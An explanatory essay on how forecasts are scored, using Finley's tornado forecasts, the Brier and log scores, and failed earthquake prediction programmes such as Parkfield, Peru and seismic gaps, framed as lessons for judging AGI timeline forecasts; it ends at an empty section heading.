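# What failed prediction programmes in seismology, economics and fusion teach about forecasting AI timelines

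## Forecasts, baselines and how skill is measured

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The most commonly named level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive work, though definitions differ and forecast dates change with them. Researchers who survey the field often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

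In 2026, forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected AGI in two to three years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put it at 2050. A ministry's plans would depend on which forecast it believed, but the dates alone don't show which deserves more trust.

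Seismologists, economists and fusion researchers have all run programmes that issued confident forecasts. Many of those forecasts did poorly, either against what happened or against a simple rule of thumb. To decide whether their record tells us how to treat a predicted date for AGI, we need to know what makes a forecast bad. That is hard to judge from the outcome alone, because careful forecasters are sometimes wrong and careless ones are often right.

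### Prediction, forecast and plan

Even seismologists often confuse "prediction" and "forecast", according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025). *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) defines a prediction as a flat statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a given region, time window and magnitude range, while a forecast gives a probability greater than zero and less than one. These definitions come from an international commission that Italy's civil protection department appointed after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. In an example from *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008), saying that a magnitude 6 earthquake will strike near San Francisco in the next 30 days is a prediction, and saying that there is a 90% chance of one is a forecast. Some seismologists instead call statements about the next few weeks predictions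 and those about the next year or more forecasts. "Forecast" is also the general word for both kinds of statement.

A prediction is right or wrong by the end of its window, but a probabilistic forecast is harder to judge. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of an earthquake and none comes, this may be the one case in ten that she allowed for. Only a run of forecasts can show whether events she gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. A prediction can also be right without showing any skill. Rundle, Stein and colleagues (2022) count a prediction as meaningful only if it fixes the place, time and size more precisely than chance would, given the known statistics of earthquakes in the area. Predicting a small tremor somewhere in Japan next week is uninformative because small tremors happen there every week.

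A plan looks like a forecast but is conditional. "With this money, we will have a working reactor by 2040" only predicts what happens if the money comes. If it doesn't come and there is no reactor, critics will call this a failed forecast, and the planners will correctly answer that nobody tested it. To make a statement that others can score, planners also have to say how likely they are to get the money and what they expect without it. Suppose an engineer gives an 80% chance of a reactor by 2040 with full funding and 5% without it, and puts the chance of full funding at 25%. Headlines would report the 80%, but her overall forecast is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 24%.

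AI timelines are also conditional. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so a large war would leave their forecasts untested. Hassabis runs one of the companies trying to build AGI, so his date is partly a statement of what his own company intends to do.

### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

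The first serious argument about how to judge forecasts began with the tornado forecasts of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. In March 1884 he started issuing them twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. For each district and period, usually eight hours, he marked conditions as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, then counted these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results for March, April and May into one table.

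| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published them, G. K. Gilbert wrote in the same journal to point out a "serious fallacy". Someone who had forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

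Gilbert's "no tornado every time" is a baseline, a simple forecast that a method has to beat before anyone credits it with knowledge. Weather forecasters usually use either climatology, which is the long-run average rate, or persistence, which assumes no change from the latest observation. Skill is how much better a forecast does than the baseline. The comparison is needed because forecasts may become more accurate merely because the weather has become easier to forecast, according to the World Meteorological Organization's online guide, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*.

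Finley's forecasts did show some skill. When he forecast a tornado, one occurred 28% of the time. When he forecast none, one occurred less than 1% of the time. A tornado was therefore about 33 times as likely where he forecast one as where he didn't, and he correctly forecast 28 of the 51 reported tornadoes. Some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley thought his 800-odd reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't reveal this skill, because it mostly reflects the 2,680 easy cases in which he correctly forecast no tornado.

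Gilbert corrected for the hits that a guesser would have had by luck. Anyone who issued 100 warnings at random would have hit about two tornadoes (100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8). Gilbert subtracted those from both the hits and the total number of occasions with a warning or a tornado, which gave (28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.216, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than luck. The philosopher C. S. Peirce got 0.523 from the same table by taking the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (28 of 51) and subtracting the share of occasions without a tornado on which Finley raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752). The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a different correction for luck and got 0.355.

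One general formula shows how much hangs on the baseline. Where a lower score is better, the skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score).

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. If we score Finley's tornado forecasts by the number of errors, he made 95, while forecasting "no tornado" every time would have produced 51, so his skill is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86. Someone who issued the same number of warnings at random would make about 147.4 errors, and against that baseline his skill is 1 − 95/147.4 = 0.355, which is Doolittle's figure. Both calculations are correct, so a forecaster who chooses the baseline afterwards can make the same forecasts look skilful or unskilful. This is one reason earthquake testing centres fix the baseline in advance.

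### Scoring a probability

Part of Finley's trouble was that he could only forecast "yes" or "no". Warning people of a 28% chance of a tornado is valuable, but a "yes" at that probability would usually be wrong. Forecasters judge probabilities with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known scoring rule for probability forecasts. For an event that either happens or does not, the modern Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who states 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who states 50% every time scores 0.25. The figures in Brier's 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, are twice as large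 because he added the error for "no rain" to the error for "rain". The ten rain forecasts in his worked example have an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The doubling cancels out in the skill score, which is 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55, meaning that the forecasts had 55% less error than the baseline.

Brier wanted a rule that nobody could game. Forecasters, he complained, were tempted to forecast something other than what they thought would occur, because it was easier to work out what would please the scoring system than to analyse the weather. His score removes the temptation, and the algebra is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q and states p. Her expected score is

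q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on how uncertain the weather is. The other term is zero when she states exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects to score 0.21. If she says 100% instead, she expects 0.30, which is worse.

Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, express the requirement as an inequality in which the forecaster's true belief must have a strictly better expected score than any other forecast. Many reasonable-looking rules fail this requirement. If the penalty is the distance between p and y, without the square, the same forecaster expects 0.42 if she is honest and 0.30 if she claims certainty, so she gains by exaggerating. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*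 (2023) explains that counting right and wrong answers cannot separate forecasts on the same side of 50%, so 51% and 99% earn the same mark.

The log score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who states 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The log score differs most from the Brier score at the extremes. A forecaster who states 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, just short of the maximum, and a log score of 4.6. One who states 100% and is wrong gets an infinite log score, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterwards.

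Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, explain the log score, where lower is better, with a coin that lands heads one time in four. A forecaster who knows the odds and states 25% expects to score 0.562 a toss, while one who assumes the coin is fair and states 50% scores 0.693. The difference, 0.131, is the most anyone can gain over the fair-coin forecast by knowing the coin's true odds. Seismologists do the same kind of subtraction for earthquakes and call the result information gain.

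The Brier and log scores are both proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs, but the two can disagree about who is better. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. For example, if 19 of 20 events happen, a forecaster who states 99.9% each time gets a better Brier score than one who states 85% (0.050 against 0.058, where lower is better) but a worse log score (0.35 against 0.25). The choice has practical effects, since the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

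None of these numbers measures usefulness. The WMO guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but helps nobody. Conversely, a forecast can be useful even when the probability is low. Murphy quotes Nichols's 1890 observation that a probability too low for an ordinary weather forecast might be high enough to justify a tornado warning. Similarly, a government could sensibly prepare for a 10% chance that AGI comes soon without predicting that it will.

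### Calibration, and tests before and after the event

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when it was 80% or more, it rained only half of the time. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but was far too confident when he gave high chances of rain, and Brier suggested that he adjust his scale. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without having any skill, by stating the long-run average every day.

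The same repair improves Finley's record. If each "tornado" is replaced with 28% and each "no tornado" with 0.85%, the rates at which tornadoes followed those forecasts, his skill becomes 0.14, measured by the Brier score against a baseline that always forecasts the average rate of 1.8%. The improvement doesn't reflect any better knowledge of the weather on his part. But the percentages are calculated from the same 2,803 occasions being scored, so the result benefits from hindsight.

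That makes it a retrospective test, one on past data that the forecaster could have seen. In a prospective test, the forecaster fixes the forecast before the outcomes happen. Retrospective tests overstate skill because people fit their methods to quirks of the past data, often without noticing. Finley gains little from this, with only two numbers to fit, but a model with twenty adjustable parameters and a few dozen past earthquakes could gain a great deal.

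Italian seismologists have used both prospective and retrospective tests on the same forecasts. On 1 August 2009 the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of testing centres, opened an experiment in Italy, and researchers lodged eighteen five-year and ten-year forecasts at ETH Zurich. The prospective test depended on earthquakes that had not yet happened. Meanwhile, *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) checked twelve of the eighteen against two catalogues of past Italian earthquakes. A poor result would have been a warning, but a good one could not show that a forecast would work on future earthquakes.

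A prospective test requires waiting for outcomes, and the wait is longest for rare events. According to the WMO guide, skill scores are unstable in small samples, and the rarer the event, the more cases a tester needs. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build up a record on that question alone.

Testers also have to be able to tell that the event has happened. Writing about weather in 1889, H. H. Clayton insisted that figures for forecasting success mean something only if the phenomena are clearly defined and the public knows the definitions. Forecasters now call such definitions resolution criteria. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, found no definition in the report by which to score that prediction. The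 Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a question that counts AGI as existing once more than half of the panellists agree that it does. This rule measures expert opinion and only indirectly machines, but a scorer could apply it.

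## Earthquake prediction programmes and why they failed

G. K. Gilbert, the geologist who corrected Sergeant Finley's tornado figures in 1884, published a theory of earthquakes the same year. He thought a large earthquake would make another one less likely for a while. *Seismic gaps and earthquakes* (Rong, Jackson and Kagan, 2003) traces the idea from Gilbert to H. F. Reid, who worked out the mechanism in 1910. The two sides of a fault creep past each other while friction locks the fault, so the rock bends and stress builds until the fault slips and the rock springs back. Seismologists call this elastic rebound and still accept it. Reid also speculated that one could use the size of the last slip and the rate at which strain was returning to estimate roughly when the next earthquake would come. He left this out when he restated the theory a year later.

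The earthquake prediction programmes of the 1970s and 1980s relied on two ideas. The first was that a fault needs time to reload, so large earthquakes should recur at fairly regular intervals, and the places that have gone longest without one should be next. The second was that rock changes as it nears breaking point, so instruments might detect a warning sign, or precursor, days or months ahead. Elastic rebound, the theory that earthquakes release stress built up along a fault, guarantees neither regular intervals nor detectable precursors. Stress can build steadily and still be released at irregular times, and rock can break without any change measurable at the surface.

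### The optimism of the 1970s

Before the 1970s most leading seismologists thought earthquake prediction was infeasible. Opinion shifted in 1973, when Christopher Scholz, Lynn Sykes and Yash Aggarwal proposed the dilatancy-diffusion theory. They argued that tiny cracks open in rock close to breaking point, and groundwater then seeps into them. This would explain a range of odd observations before earthquakes, such as changes in the speed of seismic waves, and mean that such observations could be used as warnings.

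Scholz (1997), in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?*, later called the decade the "heyday of scientific cockiness" about prediction. Seismologists hoped for routine prediction within ten years, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. But Charles Richter, who devised the magnitude scale, complained in 1977 that journalists and the public rushed to any suggestion of prediction "like hogs toward a full trough".

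Japan and the United States both funded earthquake prediction in the 1970s. Japan had run a small prediction programme since 1965 and doubled its budget in 1974. By 1978 it had stopped calling the work research and had committed itself to predicting a magnitude 8 earthquake in the Tokai district, west of Tokyo. In 1976 the US government created a National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council to review predictions before they caused public controversy. Congress set up a National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program in 1977, but prediction was never more than 20% of the share that the US Geological Survey ran.

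### Haicheng and Tangshan

A Chinese success did most to raise expectations. On the evening of 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck near Haicheng, a city of 90,000 people in north-eastern China, and destroyed or badly damaged almost 90% of its buildings. Officials had already evacuated much of the population. The US Geological Survey wrote that there might ordinarily have been 100,000 casualties, since most people would be indoors on such a cold night, and called the prediction "an extraordinary achievement".

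An American team went to China in 1976 to investigate the reported prediction of the 1975 Haicheng earthquake. According to Scholz, the team found an unusually strong run of foreshocks, the small earthquakes that sometimes precede a large one, and widespread public fervour. This was during the Cultural Revolution, and the authorities had declared that the masses could predict earthquakes by their own efforts. *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) quotes an American report that belief in prediction had become a test of political loyalty. It also points out that the foreshocks began more than 24 hours before the main shock and that residents could feel many of them, so some people may have left their homes without any order. The first reports claimed very few deaths. A Chinese official publication of 1988 gave 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries, and the USGS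 catalogue *Historic Earthquakes* now lists more than 2,000 deaths.

In 2006, Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues used Chinese records that had been secret for decades to reconstruct the events more fully. They found that there was no official short-term prediction and that the foreshocks set off the evacuation, according to the magazine That's (*This Day in History*). They did accept that there had been a warning of some kind, which they described as a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgement and good luck, according to the geology blog Highly Allochthonous (*A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?*, 2006). Li Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Beijing Review (2013) that the ground measurements supposedly supporting the prediction lay within the margin of error.

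The Haicheng warning was real and probably saved many lives, but it depended on foreshocks, which made it hard to repeat. In July 1976, less than eighteen months later, an earthquake in the city of Tangshan killed at least 240,000 people. It had no comparable foreshocks, and nobody issued a warning.

Some researchers still think the signs were there. *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) pools the anomalies that Chinese stations reported before each event, in well water, radon, ground level, magnetism and other measurements, and finds that their number accelerated as the earthquakes approached. The stations reported these anomalies in real time, which counts in the paper's favour, but researchers devised the method for adding them up more than forty years later, knowing when both earthquakes had happened. They also tested it on only two cases, which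 they chose because large earthquakes followed. To know whether the method works, we would also need its results for years and provinces without large earthquakes.

### A date for Peru

Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, publicly named a date for an earthquake in Peru. *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) recounts the episode from the seismologists' side. Brady studied rock bursts, the violent fractures that sometimes occur in deep mines, and believed that a rise in tiny cracks followed by a lull came before them. He also believed that rock breaks in the same way at every scale, so the same pattern must come before earthquakes. When the aftershocks of a magnitude 8.1 earthquake off Lima in October 1974 died away abruptly, he concluded that a much larger earthquake was coming on the fault. William Spence of the USGS supported him.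 Spence had organised a 1976 conference on prediction whose report described seismologists as recognising "numerous physical precursors to earthquakes".

Brady revised his prediction several times. In August 1977 he expected a magnitude 8.4 earthquake in late 1980. By June 1978 he expected one of magnitude 9.2 in October or November 1981. By April 1981 he was predicting a large foreshock on 28 June, with a main shock of magnitude 9 or more to follow. He then moved the foreshock date to 10 July.

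USGS scientists doubted all of this early on but hesitated to attack it. One of them, Rob Wesson, asked in a 1980 letter who would want to say that Peru would have no large earthquake in the next few years. Peru has large earthquakes often enough that such a denial would have been reckless. The sceptics needed a baseline, the ordinary chance of such an earthquake over the same period, so that they could say the prediction gave no reason to think the chance was higher.

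The evaluation council heard Brady in January 1981. He talked about relativity and "cosmological horizons" until the chairman, Clarence Allen, stopped him because nobody could follow. When the council pressed him for an equation, he produced one in which the warning pattern lasts longer before larger earthquakes. Members saw at once that this conflicted with his prediction, because he had found an eight-year pattern before the 1971 Sylmar earthquake in California but expected a far larger earthquake in Peru after a seven-year one. The council reported that nothing he had shown them "lends substance to the predicted times, locations, and magnitudes".

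The rejection did little to calm Peruvians. John Filson of the USGS, who flew to Lima that June, found that property values had dropped sharply and that his hotel's bookings were at about a third of normal. The Peruvian Red Cross had asked the United States for 100,000 body bags, and the request had leaked. Lima may have been less disrupted than this suggests, as *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction* (Olson and Olson, 2001) found widespread anxiety but only modest changes in behaviour, along with a temporary rise in insurance cover. Spence withdrew his support in June, when an expected foreshock did not occur, and 28 June passed without a major earthquake. Brady withdrew the prediction on 20 July.

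### Parkfield, from the intervals to the window

Unlike Haicheng and Peru, Parkfield, a hamlet on the San Andreas fault in central California, seemed to have earthquakes regular enough that scientists could wait for the next one with their instruments in place. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) listed six episodes of magnitude 6 earthquakes there since 1857. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes began at the same spot, were the same size and ruptured the fault in the same direction, and each followed a magnitude 5.1 foreshock by 17 minutes.

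| Earthquake | Years since the one before | Date on Bakun and Lindh's line |
|---|---|---|
| 1857 | | 1858 |
| 1881 | 24 | 1880 |
| 1901 | 20 | 1901 |
| 1922 | 21 | 1923 |
| 1934 | 12 | 1945 |
| 1966 | 32 | 1966 |
| Next | | 1988 |

The average interval between Parkfield earthquakes is 21.9 years, which put the next one in 1988. But one interval was 12 years and the next was 32. Bakun and Lindh explained this variation by treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception. They proposed that the fault normally slips when stress reaches a fixed limit, but that a foreshock triggered it about a decade early in 1934. The 1966 earthquake then came on schedule, 44 years or two average intervals after 1922. In this model, an earthquake can come early but not late.

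They therefore left 1934 out and drew the best straight line through the other five dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × n,

where n is the earthquake's place in the sequence, with 1966 still counted as the sixth. For the seventh, the line gives 1988.0, and the usual formula for the error gives a 95% range of 5.2 years either side. From this came the claim that made Parkfield famous, a 95% chance of an earthquake before 1993. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* records that the evaluation council approved it, the first prediction it had ever approved.

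The narrow range comes almost entirely from leaving out the 1934 earthquake. If we include it as the fifth in the sequence and refit the line, the best estimate falls to 1983, two years before the paper appeared, and the 95% range widens to about 17 years either side. Bakun and Lindh had a physical reason for the omission, but they arrived at it after seeing which date did not fit. Although their model allowed for early earthquakes, their published range left no room for another one. Five points are also few for estimating how far the dates scatter around a line, and fitting a straight line assumes that the earthquakes recur at a fixed interval.

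Bakun and Lindh knew some of this. In a note at the end of their paper, they call the significance of the 95% range "extremely limited" because of the small sample, and give a different calculation with a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993. They also calculate that if earthquakes came at random at the average rate, the chance over those 8.2 years would be 1 − exp(−8.2/21.9), or 31%. The 67% forecast was much better than the headline one because it came with a probability, a deadline and a baseline to beat, but the council and the press took up the 95% figure.

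The predicted earthquake had not occurred by the end of spring 1993. For that outcome the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.90 for the 95% forecast, 0.45 for the 67% forecast and 0.10 for the random baseline. A single miss is weak evidence against the 67% forecast. But a 95% forecast should miss only one time in twenty, so the miss seriously weakened the case for the fixed-limit model, which ruled out late earthquakes. *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*, written after the window closed, says that studies giving a 95% chance "now appear to have been over-simplified".

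Researchers soon offered explanations for the delay. Jim Savage of the USGS argued that the forecast had considered only one of several possible patterns of recurrence. Steve Miller suggested that a 1983 earthquake at nearby Coalinga had delayed the expected one. Bakun and Lindh had mentioned Coalinga in 1985 and said that its effect was unknown, but their 95% range did not allow for it.

The awaited Parkfield earthquake struck on 28 September 2004 at magnitude 6.0, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Parkfield Bibliography*. Bakun and Lindh had predicted the place and size correctly. But it came 38 years after the 1966 earthquake, a longer gap than any in their table, and the dense network of instruments around the fault picked up no clear warning beforehand.

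Parkfield's history also shows why the Haicheng prediction was hard to repeat. Bakun and Lindh found no reports of foreshocks before the earthquakes of 1881, 1901 and 1922. In 1956 and 1975, shocks of about magnitude 5, much like an early foreshock of the 1934 earthquake, struck near where the 1934 and 1966 ruptures began, but no large earthquake followed. Raising an alarm at every such shock would have given warning of two earthquakes, one of them 17 minutes ahead, probably missed three and produced at least two false alarms.

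Meanwhile, large earthquakes struck elsewhere. In June 1992 many of America's leading seismologists gathered at Santa Cruz to review the Parkfield experiment (National Academies, *A Positron Named Priscilla*, 1994). On the morning the meeting was due to open, the magnitude 7.3 Landers earthquake struck southern California, on faults for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction. Nobody predicted the Northridge earthquake in 1994 or the Kobe earthquake in 1995 either. In 1976 Japanese researchers had described the Tokai earthquake as imminent, but it had still not happened by 1997 (Geller et al., 1997).

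### Seismic gaps around the Pacific

Testing the Parkfield prediction took decades because it covered only one fault. A forecast that covers many faults produces results much faster. In 1979 William McCann and colleagues mapped 125 zones around the Pacific Rim by the time since their last large earthquake. They coloured the zones with the longest time since a large earthquake red and the recently ruptured ones green. They rated the red zones, or "seismic gaps", as having the greatest potential for another large earthquake.

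Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, checked the map against the more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above in its first ten years. They rejected the idea that risk rises after a long quiet period and found that it tended to be higher where earthquakes had recently happened. Stuart Nishenko and Lynn Sykes objected, partly over which earthquakes should count, and argued that the map was meant for magnitude 7.5 and above. Rong and colleagues later tested the map on twenty years of data using both thresholds, and it failed with each. At the magnitude 7 threshold, about 48% of the orange and green zones had an earthquake. If red zones were one and a half times as likely to have one, about 12 of the 17 red zones should have had an earthquake. Only four or five did, depending on the catalogue, and the chance of five or fewer would have been about 1 in 3,000.

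By then Nishenko had made the idea far easier to test. For about a hundred zones, he gave the probability of a "characteristic" earthquake, one of a size supposedly typical of that zone, within 5, 10 and 20 years from the start of 1989. Adding up the probabilities for one of these periods gives the number of zones expected to have such an earthquake in that time.

| Period from 1989 | Nishenko's forecast | Random baseline | Observed |
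|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.2 | | 2 |
| 10 years | about 17.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

*New Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (Kagan and Jackson, 1995) reports the five-year result, and Rong and colleagues report the ten-year one. The baseline spreads the earthquakes of 1977 to 1988 smoothly over the map and assumes that they strike at random, at a constant rate. Chance could explain the baseline's slight underestimate of the number of earthquakes, but not the larger error in Nishenko's forecast. Lowering every threshold by half a magnitude, in case the characteristic sizes were set a little too high, brings the forecast total close enough to the observed one. But the forecast still gives its high probabilities to the wrong zones and does worse than the baseline.

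Kagan and Jackson found three causes, two of them counting errors. Nishenko could estimate an interval only for zones with at least two past earthquakes, so his forecast favoured zones that had been unusually active. He also ignored the quiet time before the first recorded earthquake and after the last. If a zone's records run from 1800 to 1990 and show earthquakes in 1900 and 1940, the one complete interval is 40 years, but the whole record averages one earthquake every 95 years. The third cause was the physical assumption that each zone releases all its strain in earthquakes of one size, when smaller and larger ones release a good deal of it.

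The same kind of selection may have made Parkfield look more predictable than it was. Seismologists chose it because its earthquakes looked regular, and among many stretches of fault with five or six known earthquakes each, a few will look regular by chance.

### Electrical signals in Greece

In Greece the argument was over short-term warnings. From 1982, three physicists, Panayiotis Varotsos, Kessar Alexopoulos and Kostas Nomicos, claimed they could predict earthquakes from electrical signals in the ground. Other scientists named the method VAN after their initials. By 1996 the dispute filled a whole issue of *Geophysical Research Letters*. It continued in 1998 in *Physics Today*, where Varotsos and two colleagues defended the method against several critics (Stavrakakis, Geller and colleagues, 1998, *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized*).

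Both sides accepted that earthquakes had followed some of the VAN predictions, but they disagreed about how many would have done so by chance, since earthquakes are common in Greece. If an earthquake large enough to count strikes the predicted area once every 100 days on average, a prediction with a 22-day window has a 20% probability of coming true by chance, and one with a 60-day window has a 45% probability. Allowing some error in location or magnitude raises these probabilities further.

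Even that calculation is too favourable to VAN, because earthquakes cluster. Rong and colleagues note that when two earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more strike close together, the most common time between them is close to zero. If the rate triples for a few weeks after an earthquake, someone who then issues a 22-day prediction will be right 48% of the time without measuring any signal. A fair test of VAN has to compare it with a baseline that accounts for clustering.

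Geller and colleagues, three of whom had published statistical tests of Varotsos's method, concluded that his claims were without merit. They said that some of the signals came from industry and that no compelling evidence tied the rest to earthquakes. In their view, the controversy had lasted so long because Varotsos had not stated his claims as unambiguous, testable hypotheses. If his predictions had used fixed time windows, areas and magnitudes, a few years of Greek earthquakes would have settled much of the argument.

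### Geller's critique and the replies

The VAN dispute was part of a broader attack on earthquake prediction. In *Earthquake Prediction* (1997), Geller reviewed more than a century of research and found "no obvious successes". He, Jackson, Kagan and Francesco Mulargia published a shorter version of the argument in *Science* the same year.

Part of their argument was physical. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and the number falls with size along one smooth curve over almost the whole range. They took this to suggest that a large earthquake is a small one that failed to stop. Whether it stops depends on fine details of stress and friction throughout a large volume of rock, and nobody can measure these. If so, nothing special happens before a large earthquake that an instrument could detect.

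The programmes also failed because the evidence for precursors was weak. Researchers had reported thousands of them, nearly always after the earthquake. The reported signs differed from one earthquake to the next and often appeared at only one station. A group of prediction researchers invited nominations for the best cases, with rules that included a precise definition of the anomaly and detection at more than one station. They received 31 nominations. None fully met the rules, though the group put three on a preliminary list.

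Max Wyss, a seismologist who had led that exercise, replied in *Science* with *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, which drew on research into foreshocks and on prediction algorithms then under test. Foreshocks are his best evidence, since they do raise the odds of a larger earthquake. This is consistent with the physical argument, because a small earthquake has some chance of growing. But the argument rules out a dependable alarm for an individual large earthquake, which the programmes had promised.

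Scholz had no doubt that many earthquakes have real precursors, but objected that nobody had looked for them properly. He wrote that the Californian tests of his dilatancy theory had been done "rather desultorily", yet his colleagues eagerly accepted the negative results and dropped the subject. Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist who worked on prediction algorithms, also thought the research worth continuing. He expected it to lead towards a successor to plate tectonics, and warned against missing chances to prepare.

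Geller and colleagues had answered this kind of objection by arguing that each failed attempt lowers the probability that the next will succeed. How far it falls depends on how good the attempts were, which is what the two sides really disagreed about. Suppose we start by thinking that usable precursors are as likely to exist as not, and that a serious search would find them one time in five if they did. After ten failed searches, the probability that they exist is about 10%. If the searches were half-hearted and would have found real precursors only one time in twenty, it is still about 37%.

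Those figures are only an illustration, but they show why both sides could disagree about the same record. Even the higher one is a weak basis for a national programme that promises warnings. Geller and colleagues wanted the money spent on estimates of shaking over 30 to 100 years, which engineers can use to design buildings. In a 1999 online debate hosted by *Nature*, one geophysicist called prediction "the alchemy of our times", according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2001).

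### How the claims went wrong

Some claims survived because nobody had specified what would count as failure. Filson worried about this in his report on Brady's moving dates, writing that if Brady could keep changing them, "he will eventually get a hit", and many people would then accept the theory. A broad region or an unstated magnitude limit has the same effect as a movable date. The Parkfield prediction failed visibly because Bakun and Lindh had fixed the place, size and deadline. Their claim deserves more respect for that than one that could never fail.

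Fitting after the fact is harder to spot because there is usually a reason for each step, as there was for setting aside the 1934 Parkfield earthquake. After the Kobe earthquake, researchers searched the records and reported many precursors that nobody had acted on beforehand. With enough instruments and kinds of signal, some readings will look unusual in the weeks before any date. Recent machine-learning methods can search many more signals, which increases the risk of mistaking chance patterns for precursors.

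Without a baseline, a forecast of a likely event can look like a success. Before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco, several seismologists had published forecasts that picked out that stretch of the San Andreas fault. Scholz, one of those seismologists, counts this as a success for long-term forecasting. Geller and colleagues cite a statistical analysis in which Savage argues strongly against that claim. The forecasts had put the earthquake within the next few decades, on a fault where large earthquakes are common, so how much credit they deserve depends on how likely such an earthquake was anyway.

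False alarms tend to go unrecorded, since few people write up a strange well reading when no earthquake follows. Clarence Allen, who chaired the hearing on Peru, had set out requirements for a proper prediction, which *Earthquake forecasting*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists. They include the chance of the earthquake happening anyway and publication in a form that makes failures as visible as successes. Journals and newspapers rarely gave failures that visibility. Rong and colleagues found 99 papers since 1995 with "seismic gaps" in their abstracts or keywords, and most accepted the idea without mentioning that it had failed its tests.

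One famous success can outweigh all of this in people's minds, as Haicheng did for a time. A more recent case comes from Myanmar, where geologists identified a 260-kilometre gap on the Sagaing fault in 2011 and estimated that it could produce an earthquake of about magnitude 7.9. In March 2025 the whole gap and a long stretch of fault beyond it ruptured in a magnitude 7.7 earthquake, according to doc.surf's *Seismic gap*. The geologists deserve credit for identifying the danger, but their success can't restore the general theory. Jackson and Kagan (2011) had already pointed out in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps* that many large earthquakes strike inside known gaps and many strike outside them. Testing whether gaps help forecast earthquakes requires counting both kinds under rules fixed beforehand, and seismologists later built testing centres to do this.

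## How an earthquake forecast testing centre works

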